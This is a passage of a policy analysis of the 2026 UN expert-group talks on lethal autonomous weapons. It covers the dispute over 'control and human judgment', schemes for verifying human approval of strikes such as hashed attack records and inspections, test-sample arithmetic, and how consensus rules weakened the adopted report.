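Israel welcomed the change. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, its delegate said that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept strongly invited people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Israel wanted the text to let people exercise judgement by designing the weapon, setting its parameters, planning the mission and deciding whether to activate the weapon, without supervising it continuously.

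The United States supported the new order because the group had never agreed on the term "human control". It said that armed forces have built automated measures of control into weapons for decades, and that these carry out human judgements. The United Kingdom similarly described human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that an army may need. Japan and South Korea also supported the new order, and India was comfortable with it.

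But Portugal feared that people could read the new phrase as allowing control without a human in the loop. Pakistan argued that only people set boundaries, limit a mission's duration, choose target profiles or retain the ability to switch a weapon off. If the text used "human" for judgement but not for control, it could suggest that a machine might control itself. Austria found the order of the two terms illogical, because a person has to judge a situation before deciding how much control it requires. Egypt worried that armies would treat technical controls as sufficient and human judgement as secondary.

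For many weapons, these arguments concern the same facts. The United States would point out that the timer that ends a Harpy's search is automatic, and Pakistan would answer that a person set it. A harder case would be software that determines, without human input, when an area has become too crowded to attack. If that counts as control, an army could rely on the software's limits on attacks to show that it was complying with the law. Even Czechia, which regarded control and judgement as means of complying with IHL and not as a new standard, said that indirect control must not allow people to transfer legal judgement to another autonomous system.

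The chair had added a sentence to reassure critics of the new order. Under it, human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from an attack's anticipated effects that the attack will comply with IHL. Delegations on both sides of the argument objected to this condition.

Norway thought the wording suggested that a decision before activation would always be enough, although IHL requires attackers to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan made a similar point about the word "provided", arguing that a state might decide in good faith beforehand that an attack would be lawful and then claim to have satisfied the paragraph, whether or not it could restrain the weapon afterwards. New Zealand wanted the text to require that people actually carry out the attack in compliance with IHL.

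The United States, Israel and Russia objected that the condition demanded too much. The United States did not think existing law requires a specific determination of legality, or that making one is always practically possible. It did agree that people must make certain judgements in good faith. Russia asked who would later decide whether a commander had forecast the effects correctly.

According to a machine-made transcript, Israel proposed replacing the condition with "provided that the use of [LAWS] will comply with applicable IHL". It wanted the paragraph to address the legal outcome, not how people reach it. But some IHL rules govern the process. A commander who sends a drone into a village without checking anything has failed to take precautions, even if the drone happens to hit an enemy tank. Readers of a sentence about outcomes alone could miss that failure if they forgot that complying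 with IHL includes taking precautions.

### The capacity to act on a judgement

Ireland was willing to work with the reversed order if the rest of the paragraph became stronger. Its proposal restored the statement that constant direct human control was unnecessary and accepted that control could be indirect. But it would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the weapon.

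Ireland's proposal addressed the time between a decision and a strike, when streets that were empty at launch may fill with people. Ireland did not want a single decision made before activation to replace human judgement indefinitely. The proposed wording would require someone to be able to stop the attack or otherwise act on a new assessment.

Singapore objected that this requirement seemed to imply constant human control and "to contradict the very notion of autonomy". It also thought the requirement would be unworkable in air defence. South Korea wanted more time to understand the idea of retained capacity, and Israel had serious concerns about it.

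Singapore's conceptual objection is weaker than its practical one. A weapon can choose and attack targets by itself while a person can still stop it, as a Phalanx crew can. The practical objection is stronger for weapons that nobody can reach than for fast ones. Taken literally, the word "throughout" would rule out a Harpy that cannot be recalled, and even an artillery shell once fired. Ireland said existing practice already met its standard, which is hard to reconcile with these examples.

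Germany liked much of the proposal but suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system", because those words might imply constant control. The deletion would answer Singapore's objection, but it would also remove most of what Ireland wanted, because an officer gives effect to a judgement simply by launching the drone.

Norway made Ireland's idea more precise by proposing that people should be able to give effect to their judgements "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". Under this wording, a shell that lands within a minute would probably not need a recall mechanism, while a drone that circles for six hours probably would. Norway's version seems the best of the three because it ties the necessary control to how much can change before the strike. But it does not settle what an army should do if the enemy jams the link needed to reassess or cancel the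 attack.

Pakistan thought the two sides were closer than they appeared. The United States had also said that people need to give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before the weapon is used. In Pakistan's account, the remaining difference was between care, meaning how a commander behaves, and capacity, meaning what the commander is able to do. A diligent commander using a weapon that nobody could restrain would satisfy a rule that required only care, but not one that required capacity.

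Brazil, Mexico, Panama and Colombia also supported Ireland's proposal or were ready to accept it. France could support the chair's text as it stood, but found parts of the Irish wording promising, especially its separation of the judgement people must make from the way they exercise control.

### The adopted words

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. Paragraph 36 had become paragraph 35 because he had deleted an earlier one. According to a machine-generated United Nations (2026) transcript, he said the paragraph reflected the previous evening's discussions, and that many delegations could accept it but some still had concerns. He left it for another informal meeting that night.

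The report that the group adopted the next day kept the reversed order, referring to "control and human judgment". Hankyoreh 21 wrote that the United States and others had taken out "human control", while Human Rights Watch said the report affirms that "human control and judgment are required" for compliance with international law. Human Rights Watch thus put "human" back in front of "control", although it had urged delegations earlier that week to keep the word attached to both nouns.

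Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. She added that nobody should read them as requiring constant, direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Earlier in the week she had argued that human control was not a rule of customary law, because such a rule needs both consistent practice by states and a belief among them that the law requires that practice.

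The chair agreed to include Turkey's statement in the record, and no delegation challenged it before he suspended the meeting. That does not make it the group's agreed interpretation, since states do not have to answer every statement they disagree with. Turkey was probably right that the report, which is not a treaty, creates no new standard. Its other point was hardly controversial, since Ireland, Norway, Pakistan and Stop Killer Robots had said they were not asking for constant direct control. Turkey did not say whether people must be able to intervene at particular moments, for example when civilians enter the area.

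At least two readings fit the words "control and human judgment":

- **Human control in substance.** Only people can decide what limits a weapon needs, so "control" means human control even without the adjective. People must be able to act on a new judgement while the weapon operates if circumstances change.
- **Human judgement with automatic control.** A person decides in good faith before launch that the attack will be lawful. Preset limits and automatic mechanisms can then supply all the control that the weapon needs, even if nobody can intervene again.

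Suppose an officer plans a six-hour Harpy mission but cannot recall the drone. The mission would fall short under the reading that Ireland and Norway tried to write into the text, because the officer could not change the attack in response to new information. It could be acceptable under the reading closer to the Israeli and American positions, if the original assessment and the limits on the search were sound. EJIL: Talk! predicted that questions left open by the report's definition of autonomous weapons would return in future negotiations, and the questions about judgement and control probably will too.

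Under both readings of the words, the judgement must be human. A weapon that chose its own missions, without anyone having judged whether the attacks were lawful, would fail under either. France, Germany and their partners proposed banning a similar weapon in 2022. But the chair's draft of 3 September did not prohibit weapons completely outside human control, so even where the states' readings overlap, they had agreed on what people need to do but not on a ban.

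## How compliance could be verified

If states ever agree on how much control people must keep, they will need a way to check whether armies comply. An inspector can count and measure armed drones and look at their bomb racks, but cannot see whether a person or a program will choose their targets, because the same drone may be able to work either way. Some weapons already find, track and rank targets and wait only for a person to approve the attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, pointed out that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a switch in its software.

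A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because gun mounts and bomb bays are visible from outside. But in *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) counted around 40 countries that already had armed drones, and did not expect them to give these up soon.

Inspecting the software would not solve the problem. Armies would find it far too intrusive, and they could upload a different version once the inspectors left. The expert group's capability test makes the task even harder, because an inspector would have to show that a drone has no autonomous mode at all, including any that its crew never use. Gubrud and Altmann consider this "virtually impossible".

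A US government commission on AI called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for technical ways to verify it. Altmann, who quotes the commission, warns that governments have sometimes used such doubts as a pretext for rejecting a treaty they did not want. Doubts about verification can still determine whether a treaty is approved, and they were a major issue in the US Senate before it rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

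### Legal reviews

The legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already provides one check, but each government reviews its own weapons. Its own lawyers usually do the work, and it seldom publishes the results.

Lawyers reviewing the invented tank-hunting drone could ask what it attacks, how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank, and where the army plans to use it. They might approve it for an empty valley but forbid it in towns. Mexico told the expert group on 2 September 2026 that such reviews are needed to identify in advance the conditions under which these weapons can be used lawfully, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a machine-generated transcript. National reviewers have an advantage over foreign inspectors because they can see the software, test results and tactical plans.

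The reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, and they can judge only what others tell them about it. An army could describe a narrower use than it intends, or get approval for a simple drone and add functions later. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS tried to prevent this by asking states to review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks its targets, or on its expected effects. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for deleting the word "significant" because it invited permissive interpretations. In September, Belgium and Mexico had similar concerns about the word "substantial". These concerns are reasonable because a small change to image-recognition software can alter its behaviour in ways that nobody notices without testing it again, so an army may have to do much of a review to learn whether it needs one.

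Other countries learn little from this process. The December draft encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, as far as national security and commercial secrecy allowed. A government that did so might explain how its lawyers work without revealing what they concluded about any particular drone.

### How many trials are enough

A review is only as good as the evidence behind it, and for an autonomous weapon most of that evidence comes from tests. Suppose an army wants to show that its drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank less than once in 1,000 times. It tests the drone on *n* civilian vehicles and sees no mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

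(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the drone fails even once, the army needs considerably more trials.

| Failure rate the army wants to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
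| 1 in 200 | About 600 | About 950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 3,300 | About 9,900 | About 15,700 |

The invented drone would need the lowest rate in the table for its long mission to be as safe as its short one. If a trial only involves running the software on a recording of a vehicle, an army could do 10,000 of them fairly cheaply. But some failures, such as leaving the search area or failing to return when ordered, may show up only in flight. At ten flights a day, 3,000 trials would take 300 days, and a major software update could mean starting again.

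The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the war where the army will use the drone. Flying a hundred times over the same thirty lorries does not give 3,000 independent trials, and if none of the thirty is a milk tanker, the tests don't show how the drone would respond to one. An enemy makes this worse by looking for cases the testers did not think of. Mexico therefore wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and accepted an ICRC suggestion that they should be representative.

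Stop Killer Robots went further, arguing that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave and cannot reliably test more complex ones. This seems too pessimistic about finding faults, since simulations can expose many in complex software. The argument is more persuasive when the aim is to prove that few faults remain, because nobody knows whether the simulations cover the situations a weapon will actually face.

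UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) describes realistic situations in which armies might use autonomous weapons. States could agree to test their weapons on a shared set of scenarios like these, which would at least make the results comparable. The testers would have to keep some scenarios secret, because developers can tune software to pass a test they have already seen.

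The armies that run the tests can also cheat, by choosing clear weather, leaving out bad results, or testing one version of the software and fielding another. Foreign observers at the trials might notice the weather and the missing results, but probably not the different software.

### The four properties

The four properties that negotiators deleted from the expert group's report sound alike, but they refer to different things and would require different checks.

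- **Predictability** means that users can foresee what the weapon will do in given circumstances. Testers could ask officers to write down before each trial what they expect, then count how often they are right.
- **Reliability** means that the weapon does its job consistently, without failing. Repeated trials measure this directly.
- **Traceability** means that investigators can later reconstruct what happened, including who gave which order and which version of the software was running. Testers could give a team the records of a trial and see whether it can work this out.
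- **Explainability** means that people can find out, in terms they understand, why the weapon chose a target.

A Harpy's choice of target should be easy to explain, because an engineer can point to the entry in its signal library that matched the radar. Image-recognition software can be reliable in tests but hard to explain, since it may identify tanks correctly 999 times in 1,000 without anyone knowing which features it responds to. A program that explains each choice would not necessarily fix this, because an explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong about the cause. A weapon can also be predictable without being reliable. For example, an officer who knows that a drone always attacks one model of milk tanker can foresee the mistake.

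In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC treated these requirements, together with the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, as a way to put IHL's prohibition on indiscriminate weapons into practice. Without them, an army can still test all four properties but has more freedom to decide which of them matter and what standard is sufficient.

### Sealed records of attacks

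Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking after an attack whether a person ordered it, since nobody can show in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode. They had in mind a strict treaty that would require a human to choose every target and start every attack, except in last-ditch defence against missiles and shells.

Their scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the code. An army can therefore hand over the code without revealing anything about the attack. For a missile fired from a drone, the scheme would work like this:

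1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The record also identifies the operator and the commander responsible, who might each have to carry a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. When the operator orders the attack, a device called a "glass box" stores the hash of the record together with the exact time. Its design is public, so other countries can check how it works. The army keeps the record itself.
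3. The control station sends the code to a second glass box on the drone, which has independently noted when the missile was fired and stored a hash of the drone's own data.
4. Inspectors from an international agency visit from time to time, collect the codes, and check that the boxes are working.
5. If somebody challenges the attack, the agency asks the army for the original record and calculates the hash again. If the two codes match, the record is the one the army sealed at the time.

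In Altmann's 2024 version, the agency could also pick attacks at random. It might wait some months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the record no longer helps an enemy.

The record could show more than whether somebody pressed a button. An operator who had a clear picture of a tank for two minutes probably made a real decision to approve the target, whereas forty approvals in forty seconds would be good evidence that the human contributed very little. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to distinguish fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and the recorded screen would help show whether they had it.

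A matching code shows only that nobody has altered the record since the army sealed it, not that the record was truthful to begin with. An army could let a program choose the target and have a soldier press the button on cue, or feed prepared images to the console. The video, the keys and the second box are there to make such tricks harder. The recorded times of the order and the shot also help, because the order must come first if it caused the shot, but an order that comes first can still be a formality. Gubrud and Altmann themselves accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command.

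The scheme also does not rule out a hidden mode. An army could build some drones without glass boxes and never register them, or write software that bypasses the box when a drone attacks by itself. Random checks would not find these attacks. If one sealed record in a hundred showed a violation, checking about 300 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same arithmetic as for the trials, but a cheating government would not seal the incriminating records. Investigators would then have to notice an attack for which no code exists and establish whose drone it was, even though its owner would blame the enemy.

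Jamming is a problem even for honest armies. In the original scheme, the code is sent to the drone by radio just after the attack. Many small drones destroy themselves when they strike, so Altmann would have them send their data to the control station beforehand. If the enemy has jammed the link, neither transmission gets through. The station would still have a record of the operator marking a target, but not of the last few hundred metres, when the drone might have lost that target and picked another.

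Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is plausible for a large aircraft that returns to base, but less so for drones that cost a few hundred dollars each and are used by the thousand. He also acknowledges that the scheme needs research and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

A similar scheme could serve a weaker rule. If states allowed a Harpy to search within limits, the army using it could seal the search area, time limit and list of radar signals at launch. After a disputed strike, the agency could compare these settings with what the drone hit, where and when. The army could not alter the recorded search area afterwards to include the place the drone struck. A code identifying the software might also show that the army was using the version it had tested, if the device reporting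 the code were trustworthy.

### Inspections, inquiries and shared information

The glass boxes depend on inspectors, who could also look for other signs of cheating. Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and basic data about their drones, as European states did for tanks and other heavy weapons under the CFE Treaty, a now defunct agreement on conventional forces. Inspectors could then visit bases and observe exercises. He would prefer that these inspectors work for an international agency, like the one that inspects chemical weapons, rather than for individual states.

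Inspectors could count operators, even though they still could not see what the software does. An army that flies 500 attack drones at once with twenty operators must be leaving a good deal to the machines. Altmann mentions similar clues on the battlefield, such as reactions too fast for a human, or a swarm that splits into more groups than an army could plausibly have operators for. A government could hide the fast reactions by adding a delay of several seconds, but it would lose much of the speed that made autonomy attractive. To hide the shortage of operators, it would have to train more of them or split its swarms into fewer groups.

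Developing a capable autonomous weapon also requires people and test ranges. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that national intelligence should be able to detect prohibited activity large enough to threaten another country's security. This was probably truer when the necessary software was rare. A company can now develop much of it for civilian drones and test it in simulation, which leaves little for satellites to photograph. Insiders may be a better source of evidence. Under the 2013 proposal, national laws would require soldiers and citizens to report violations and refuse to take part in them.

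After an incident, an inquiry can examine a single case much more closely. The British inquiry into the Tornado shot down in 2003 reconstructed the Patriot crew's mistake in detail, but that crew belonged to an ally. If a drone kills civilians on enemy territory, opposing sides hold the wreckage and the data, and neither has much reason to share. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?*, on drone swarms in Ukraine, describes the difficulty of assigning responsibility as "practical rather than doctrinal", since the law still binds states and commanders.

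An article in Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigations with binding rights of access, modeled on those in civil aviation. It argues that governments would welcome monitoring if their AI targeting systems were as precise as the makers claim. But an army with a very accurate weapon might still resist monitoring, because it may have the most to lose if an enemy learns how the weapon works. Altmann's delay before disclosure would partly address this concern. Monitoring is also easier in aviation because airlines and governments both want to avoid crashes, whereas a belligerent may want its opponent's weapons to fail.

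Less ambitious proposals would have armies keep better records for their own use. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate committee's text would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so recording them could help an army discover a fault like the milk-tanker problem before it leads to one. Other countries would learn nothing from the repository unless the United States shared its contents.

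States could start sharing information without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes for a state's attack records and confirm, when asked, that a record is authentic. A government accused of using an autonomous weapon could then release the recording, and others could check that it was unedited. In 2025 Brazil submitted a working paper on an engineering standard for confidence-building measures to the expert group, according to Reaching Critical Will's list of that year's documents. Voluntary exchange is likely to work best for governments with nothing to hide. Some would refuse to share the most revealing material, and Turkey has already ruled out any duty to hand over source code.

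### Which rules are easiest to check

The proposals for new rules differ widely in what an investigator would have to prove. The table ranks four of them from easiest to hardest to check.

| Rule | What could reveal a violation | What the government could answer |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Manuals, target profiles, sales brochures, or a sentry gun with no operator | "A soldier chose that person" |
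| Limits on area and time | The place and time of a strike, compared with settings sealed at launch | "Those were the limits we set" |
| A person approves each strike | A missing or implausible record, or more attacks than the operators could handle | "He approved it, but the link was jammed" |
| No weapons completely outside human control | Evidence that nobody ordered the mission, limited it or could influence it | "An officer ordered the launch" |

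On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again made the case for a ban on targeting people. This ban comes first because it depends on what the weapon attacks, which is fairly clear. Somebody has to specify the targets, and engineers, instructors and salespeople will know what they are. A sentry gun that fires at people also has to be installed somewhere, and witnesses can describe what it does.

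An investigator who finds software for recognising people in a captured drone would still need evidence of what the drone does after recognising a person, and of whether anyone chose that person first, to establish a violation. A tank-hunting drone may need the software to avoid people, and a drone with an operator may use it to follow someone the operator has marked.

Limits on area and time would be nearly as easy to check, and perhaps easier if a treaty set numbers. Some of these limits are physical, since a drone whose battery lasts half an hour cannot search for six hours. But the measures the expert group discussed contained no figures, so each army could choose its own limits, and an investigator would struggle to prove a violation. Sealed settings would show whether an army had kept to the limits it chose, which is useful even if those limits were loose.

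Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for the rule that an operator must approve each strike. They thought their full set of measures was enough for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people and at less important military targets, but they expected states to need something stronger for weapons that could affect the strategic balance. The approval rule ranks below the first two because an army can fake an approval or get a real one from an operator who approves everything.

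The narrow ban on weapons completely outside human control, as France, Germany and their partners worded it in 2022, is the hardest of the four to enforce. An investigator would have to prove that a weapon had no human control at any stage and no responsible chain of command. A government could rebut the charge by producing a single launch order or a map with a boundary on it. For the same reason, this is the easiest rule for an honest government to show it has obeyed, which would reassure other states. Catching an army that breaks the rule would be close to impossible unless somebody inside it talked.

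Narrow bans with different wording have similar problems. Under China's criteria, a government could clear a weapon by recalling it once in front of witnesses, who would not know whether the recall still worked in the version the government later used in war. The American-led rule covers weapons that "invariably" cause excessive harm, so a government could answer an investigator by describing one situation in which its weapon would not cause such harm. The American-led test of whether people can anticipate and control a weapon's effects is easier to check, because trials provide direct evidence.

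On the other hand, a state could probably tolerate being unable to check whether its rivals had a weapon that nobody controls, because a cheat would gain so little from one. It would worry much more about a rival that secretly kept drones able to destroy its tanks without a person's approval, while its own drones had to wait for that approval.

### The safeguards in the 2026 report

The report the expert group adopted in September 2026 leaves almost all checking to individual governments. According to the United Nations transcript of the chair's presentation, the report contains measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability. The chair did not mention any international agency, inspections or shared records of attacks.

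The report may be a little firmer on legal reviews than the earlier drafts. The December version said that states "should" conduct them. On the day the report was adopted, Turkey listed paragraph 37, on legal reviews, among the paragraphs that used the word "must", according to the United Nations transcript. But under Turkey's narrow reading of "must", the change may require nothing new of states that are not party to Additional Protocol I.

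The December draft would also have made states responsible for their own inquiries, requiring them to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might have violated IHL. Armies would therefore have investigated themselves, and the draft did not require them to publish their findings.

Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development. This weakens the basis for any future checks on a weapon before it reaches the battlefield, when changing its design is cheapest. A state bound by Article 36 must still review a weapon while developing it, whatever the report says.

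The report does not cover inspections, which is unsurprising because it is not a treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, notes that the November conference could not even agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The CCW has no inspectorate for its existing protocols. Under its amended protocol on mines, states submit annual reports and meet to discuss them. A future protocol on autonomous weapons would probably start with something similar.

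### Chemical weapons, germs and dumdum bullets

Two older treaties show the difference inspectors can make. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare their chemical weapons and the factories that could make them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the sites, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles member states had declared. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, joined it, and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

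The comparison favours inspection, but inspectors do not catch everyone. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and declared its stockpile, yet the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons. They could reach that conclusion because the organisation had laboratories, trained staff and a mandate to investigate. Nobody had a comparable way to test the Soviet claim about the meat.

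Verifying limits on autonomous drones is more like verifying a ban on biological weapons than one on chemical weapons. A militarily useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes, but the same laboratory equipment can make a vaccine or a biological weapon, and the same drone can carry permitted or banned software. States negotiated for years over inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. Governments could make both objections to inspecting drone software, with at least as much reason.

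Autonomous weapons would be easier to police than biological weapons in one respect. An army that relied on autonomous drones in a long war would use them constantly, leaving wreckage, witnesses and video, whereas a state can keep a biological weapon in a freezer for decades without using it. Checks after an attack are therefore more promising for autonomous weapons, which is a good reason for states to concentrate on records and inquiries.

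Some bans have worked without verification. Gubrud and Altmann mention those on expanding "dumdum" bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, which states regularly respect. But these weapons give an army little that it cannot get in other ways. Several also leave traces that doctors can recognise, so a victim's own government could find out that they had been used, whereas a soldier's wound from a drone does not show whether a person chose him as the target.

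The ban on anti-personnel mines is a better test, since mines are cheap and useful. That treaty has procedures for investigating suspected violations, but campaigners do much of the monitoring through the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which Gubrud and Altmann call the treaty's de facto verification mechanism. The five European states that began to leave the treaty in 2025 did so openly instead of cheating, so better inspections would have made no difference. Their departure suggests that an open loss of confidence can be as dangerous to a treaty as secret violations.

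Altmann would answer that states lose confidence partly because they cannot check each other's compliance. If one party secretly keeps a weapon that could win a battle, even honest parties will be tempted to do the same. The temptation is especially strong with drones that hunt tanks or air defences. Under an unverified ban on those, armies would have to give up a real advantage on trust, and Gubrud and Altmann's hope that the military benefits would look "uncertain and hypothetical" is harder to hold after years of jamming in Ukraine.

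It applies less to weapons that target people. Armies would want some of those too, but many have other ways to guard a border or fight infantry. An engineer or soldier who objected to the weapon would also know exactly what to report. A ban on these weapons might therefore hold up reasonably well with national laws, campaigners and an occasional inquiry. The narrow ban would probably hold up without verification, mainly because few armies would want to break it.

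## How decisions by consensus shaped the result

By September 2026, 70 of the CCW's 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate new rules on autonomous weapons. In November the review conference did not start negotiations, because the parties decide by consensus and a few governments refused. Any decision in this forum needs wording that the most reluctant government will accept.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five governments rate drafts from 0, for no new commitments, to 10, for a ban on every autonomous weapon. The strictest drafts they would accept are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. In a majority vote, a draft rated 6 would pass with three votes. By consensus, nothing above 2 can pass. The government that would accept a 9 can also veto the draft rated 2, but that would leave it with no agreement, so it will probably accept the draft unless it can get a stricter one in another forum.

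In real talks, a delegation can pretend it would accept less than it really would, and the others cannot check. A draft also has dozens of paragraphs. If one government blocks a paragraph on testing and another blocks one on ethics, the result can be weaker than the text either would have written alone.

### The September deletions

On 31 August, the first day of the expert group's last week, the chair told delegations that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. By 3 September he had a draft that Canada, France and South Korea were ready to accept as it stood. Governments that had wanted more warned against further cuts. In that day's UN transcript, Brazil calls any further dilution "untenable" and Belgium says that the group could only build up from there. The group made more cuts anyway, and Brazil and Belgium joined the consensus.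 If they had refused, they would have had no agreed text to take to the review conference.

The chair himself had already removed the paragraph that prohibited states from manufacturing weapons that nobody could use lawfully, although the group had agreed in 2019 that nobody may use such weapons. He could not find a verb that everyone accepted. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the chair thought "should" would weaken obligations states already have.

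The table lists the main elements of earlier drafts that are missing from the adopted report, along with some of those who pointed out each omission.

| What the report left out | What it could have done | Who pointed out the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Set expectations for engineers before a weapon reaches an army | Human Rights Watch |
| International law beyond IHL | Cover uses outside war, such as policing | Human Rights Watch |
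| Ethical considerations | Give a reason for restraint where the law is silent | Cuba, Ireland, Panama |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Let officers foresee mistakes and investigators reconstruct them | Cuba, Norway |
| A ban on weapons with effects that people cannot anticipate or limit | Rule out some self-learning weapons | Brazil, the ICRC |
| Human authorisation of material changes to a mission | Stop a drone from adding new targets by itself | Norway |
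| Legal reviews after modifications | Catch problems that a software update introduces | France, Ireland |

The paragraph on control may cover slightly more than IHL, although Human Rights Watch reported that it had been narrowed from all international law to IHL. When the chair presented the report a week later, he said the paragraph referred to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which can include some human rights law. Even on that reading, it would not cover a police force that uses an autonomous weapon in peacetime.

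Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on these changes. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a more detailed Washington Post account based on anonymous sources. In the final 15 hours, with the cameras off and campaigners out of the room, the two countries reportedly had about ten legal experts each, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and rewrote the text so quickly that smaller delegations struggled to respond. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. Austria publicly complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

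If this account is right, consensus favoured large delegations as well as reluctant ones. Every party formally has the same veto, but a delegation of two people cannot study a new paragraph on testing while it is arguing about another on legal reviews.

The United States and Russia gave fairly general reasons in public. On 3 September the American delegate said that the remaining work was largely technical, and that the text had to state legal principles accurately and make clear where it went beyond the law, particularly since states have joined different treaties. Russia said that some points needed fine-tuning and that it had not had time to study the new wording. Without naming them, the chair said that some delegations had a more specific objection to the paragraph on predictability and the other three properties. They thought that these were not agreed terms in IHL and that states understood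 them differently.

The American point about accuracy is reasonable, since no rule of IHL explicitly requires a weapon to be explainable. But it justifies labeling explainability as good practice, not deleting it. According to Yu, the Washington Post also noted that the Pentagon's 2023 policy contains provisions similar to some that the group removed. In June 2026, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise that policy within 90 days, and the new version had not appeared by late September. The United States may have wanted to avoid international commitments on matters it was still reconsidering at home.

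In one respect, the adopted report is weaker than what the United States, one of the most reluctant governments, once proposed. The draft articles that the United States and several allies submitted in 2023 would have allowed states to develop autonomous weapons only if people could anticipate and control their effects. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that a ban on unpredictable weapons had found broad support but was not in the final text. This can happen because every paragraph needs everyone's agreement.

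### Growing support

In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later Human Rights Watch put the number at 76. These included 70 parties to the CCW, about 55% of its membership.

Some larger figures measure a weaker commitment. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had expressed support for a binding instrument by August 2026, but a government can support a treaty in principle without being ready to start work on one. Its count of 98 states at the November conference included those that were only open to negotiating.

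The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so its votes show what happens to the same issue when no single state can block a decision. The table lists the votes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
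| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The most important change is the United States' move to opposition after voting in favour in 2023 and 2024. Israel abstained at first, then also began voting against. India moved the other way, from opposition in 2023 to abstention in 2024. China abstained in 2023 and again in 2026. Turkey abstained in 2023 and has not voted against in any of the four votes. France and Germany have been among the supporters.

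The resolution of 29 October 2026 called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). More than twice as many states voted for it as had declared themselves ready to negotiate. Part of the gap comes from countries outside the CCW, and part probably comes from governments that were willing to vote for the resolution because it bound nobody.

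### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the review conference opened on 16 November, governments had put forward very different plans for the expert group. The United States proposed a voluntary instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that states could update such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The seven states leading the push for a treaty wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported another proposal, with a draft protocol due in 2028 and 15 days of meetings a year.

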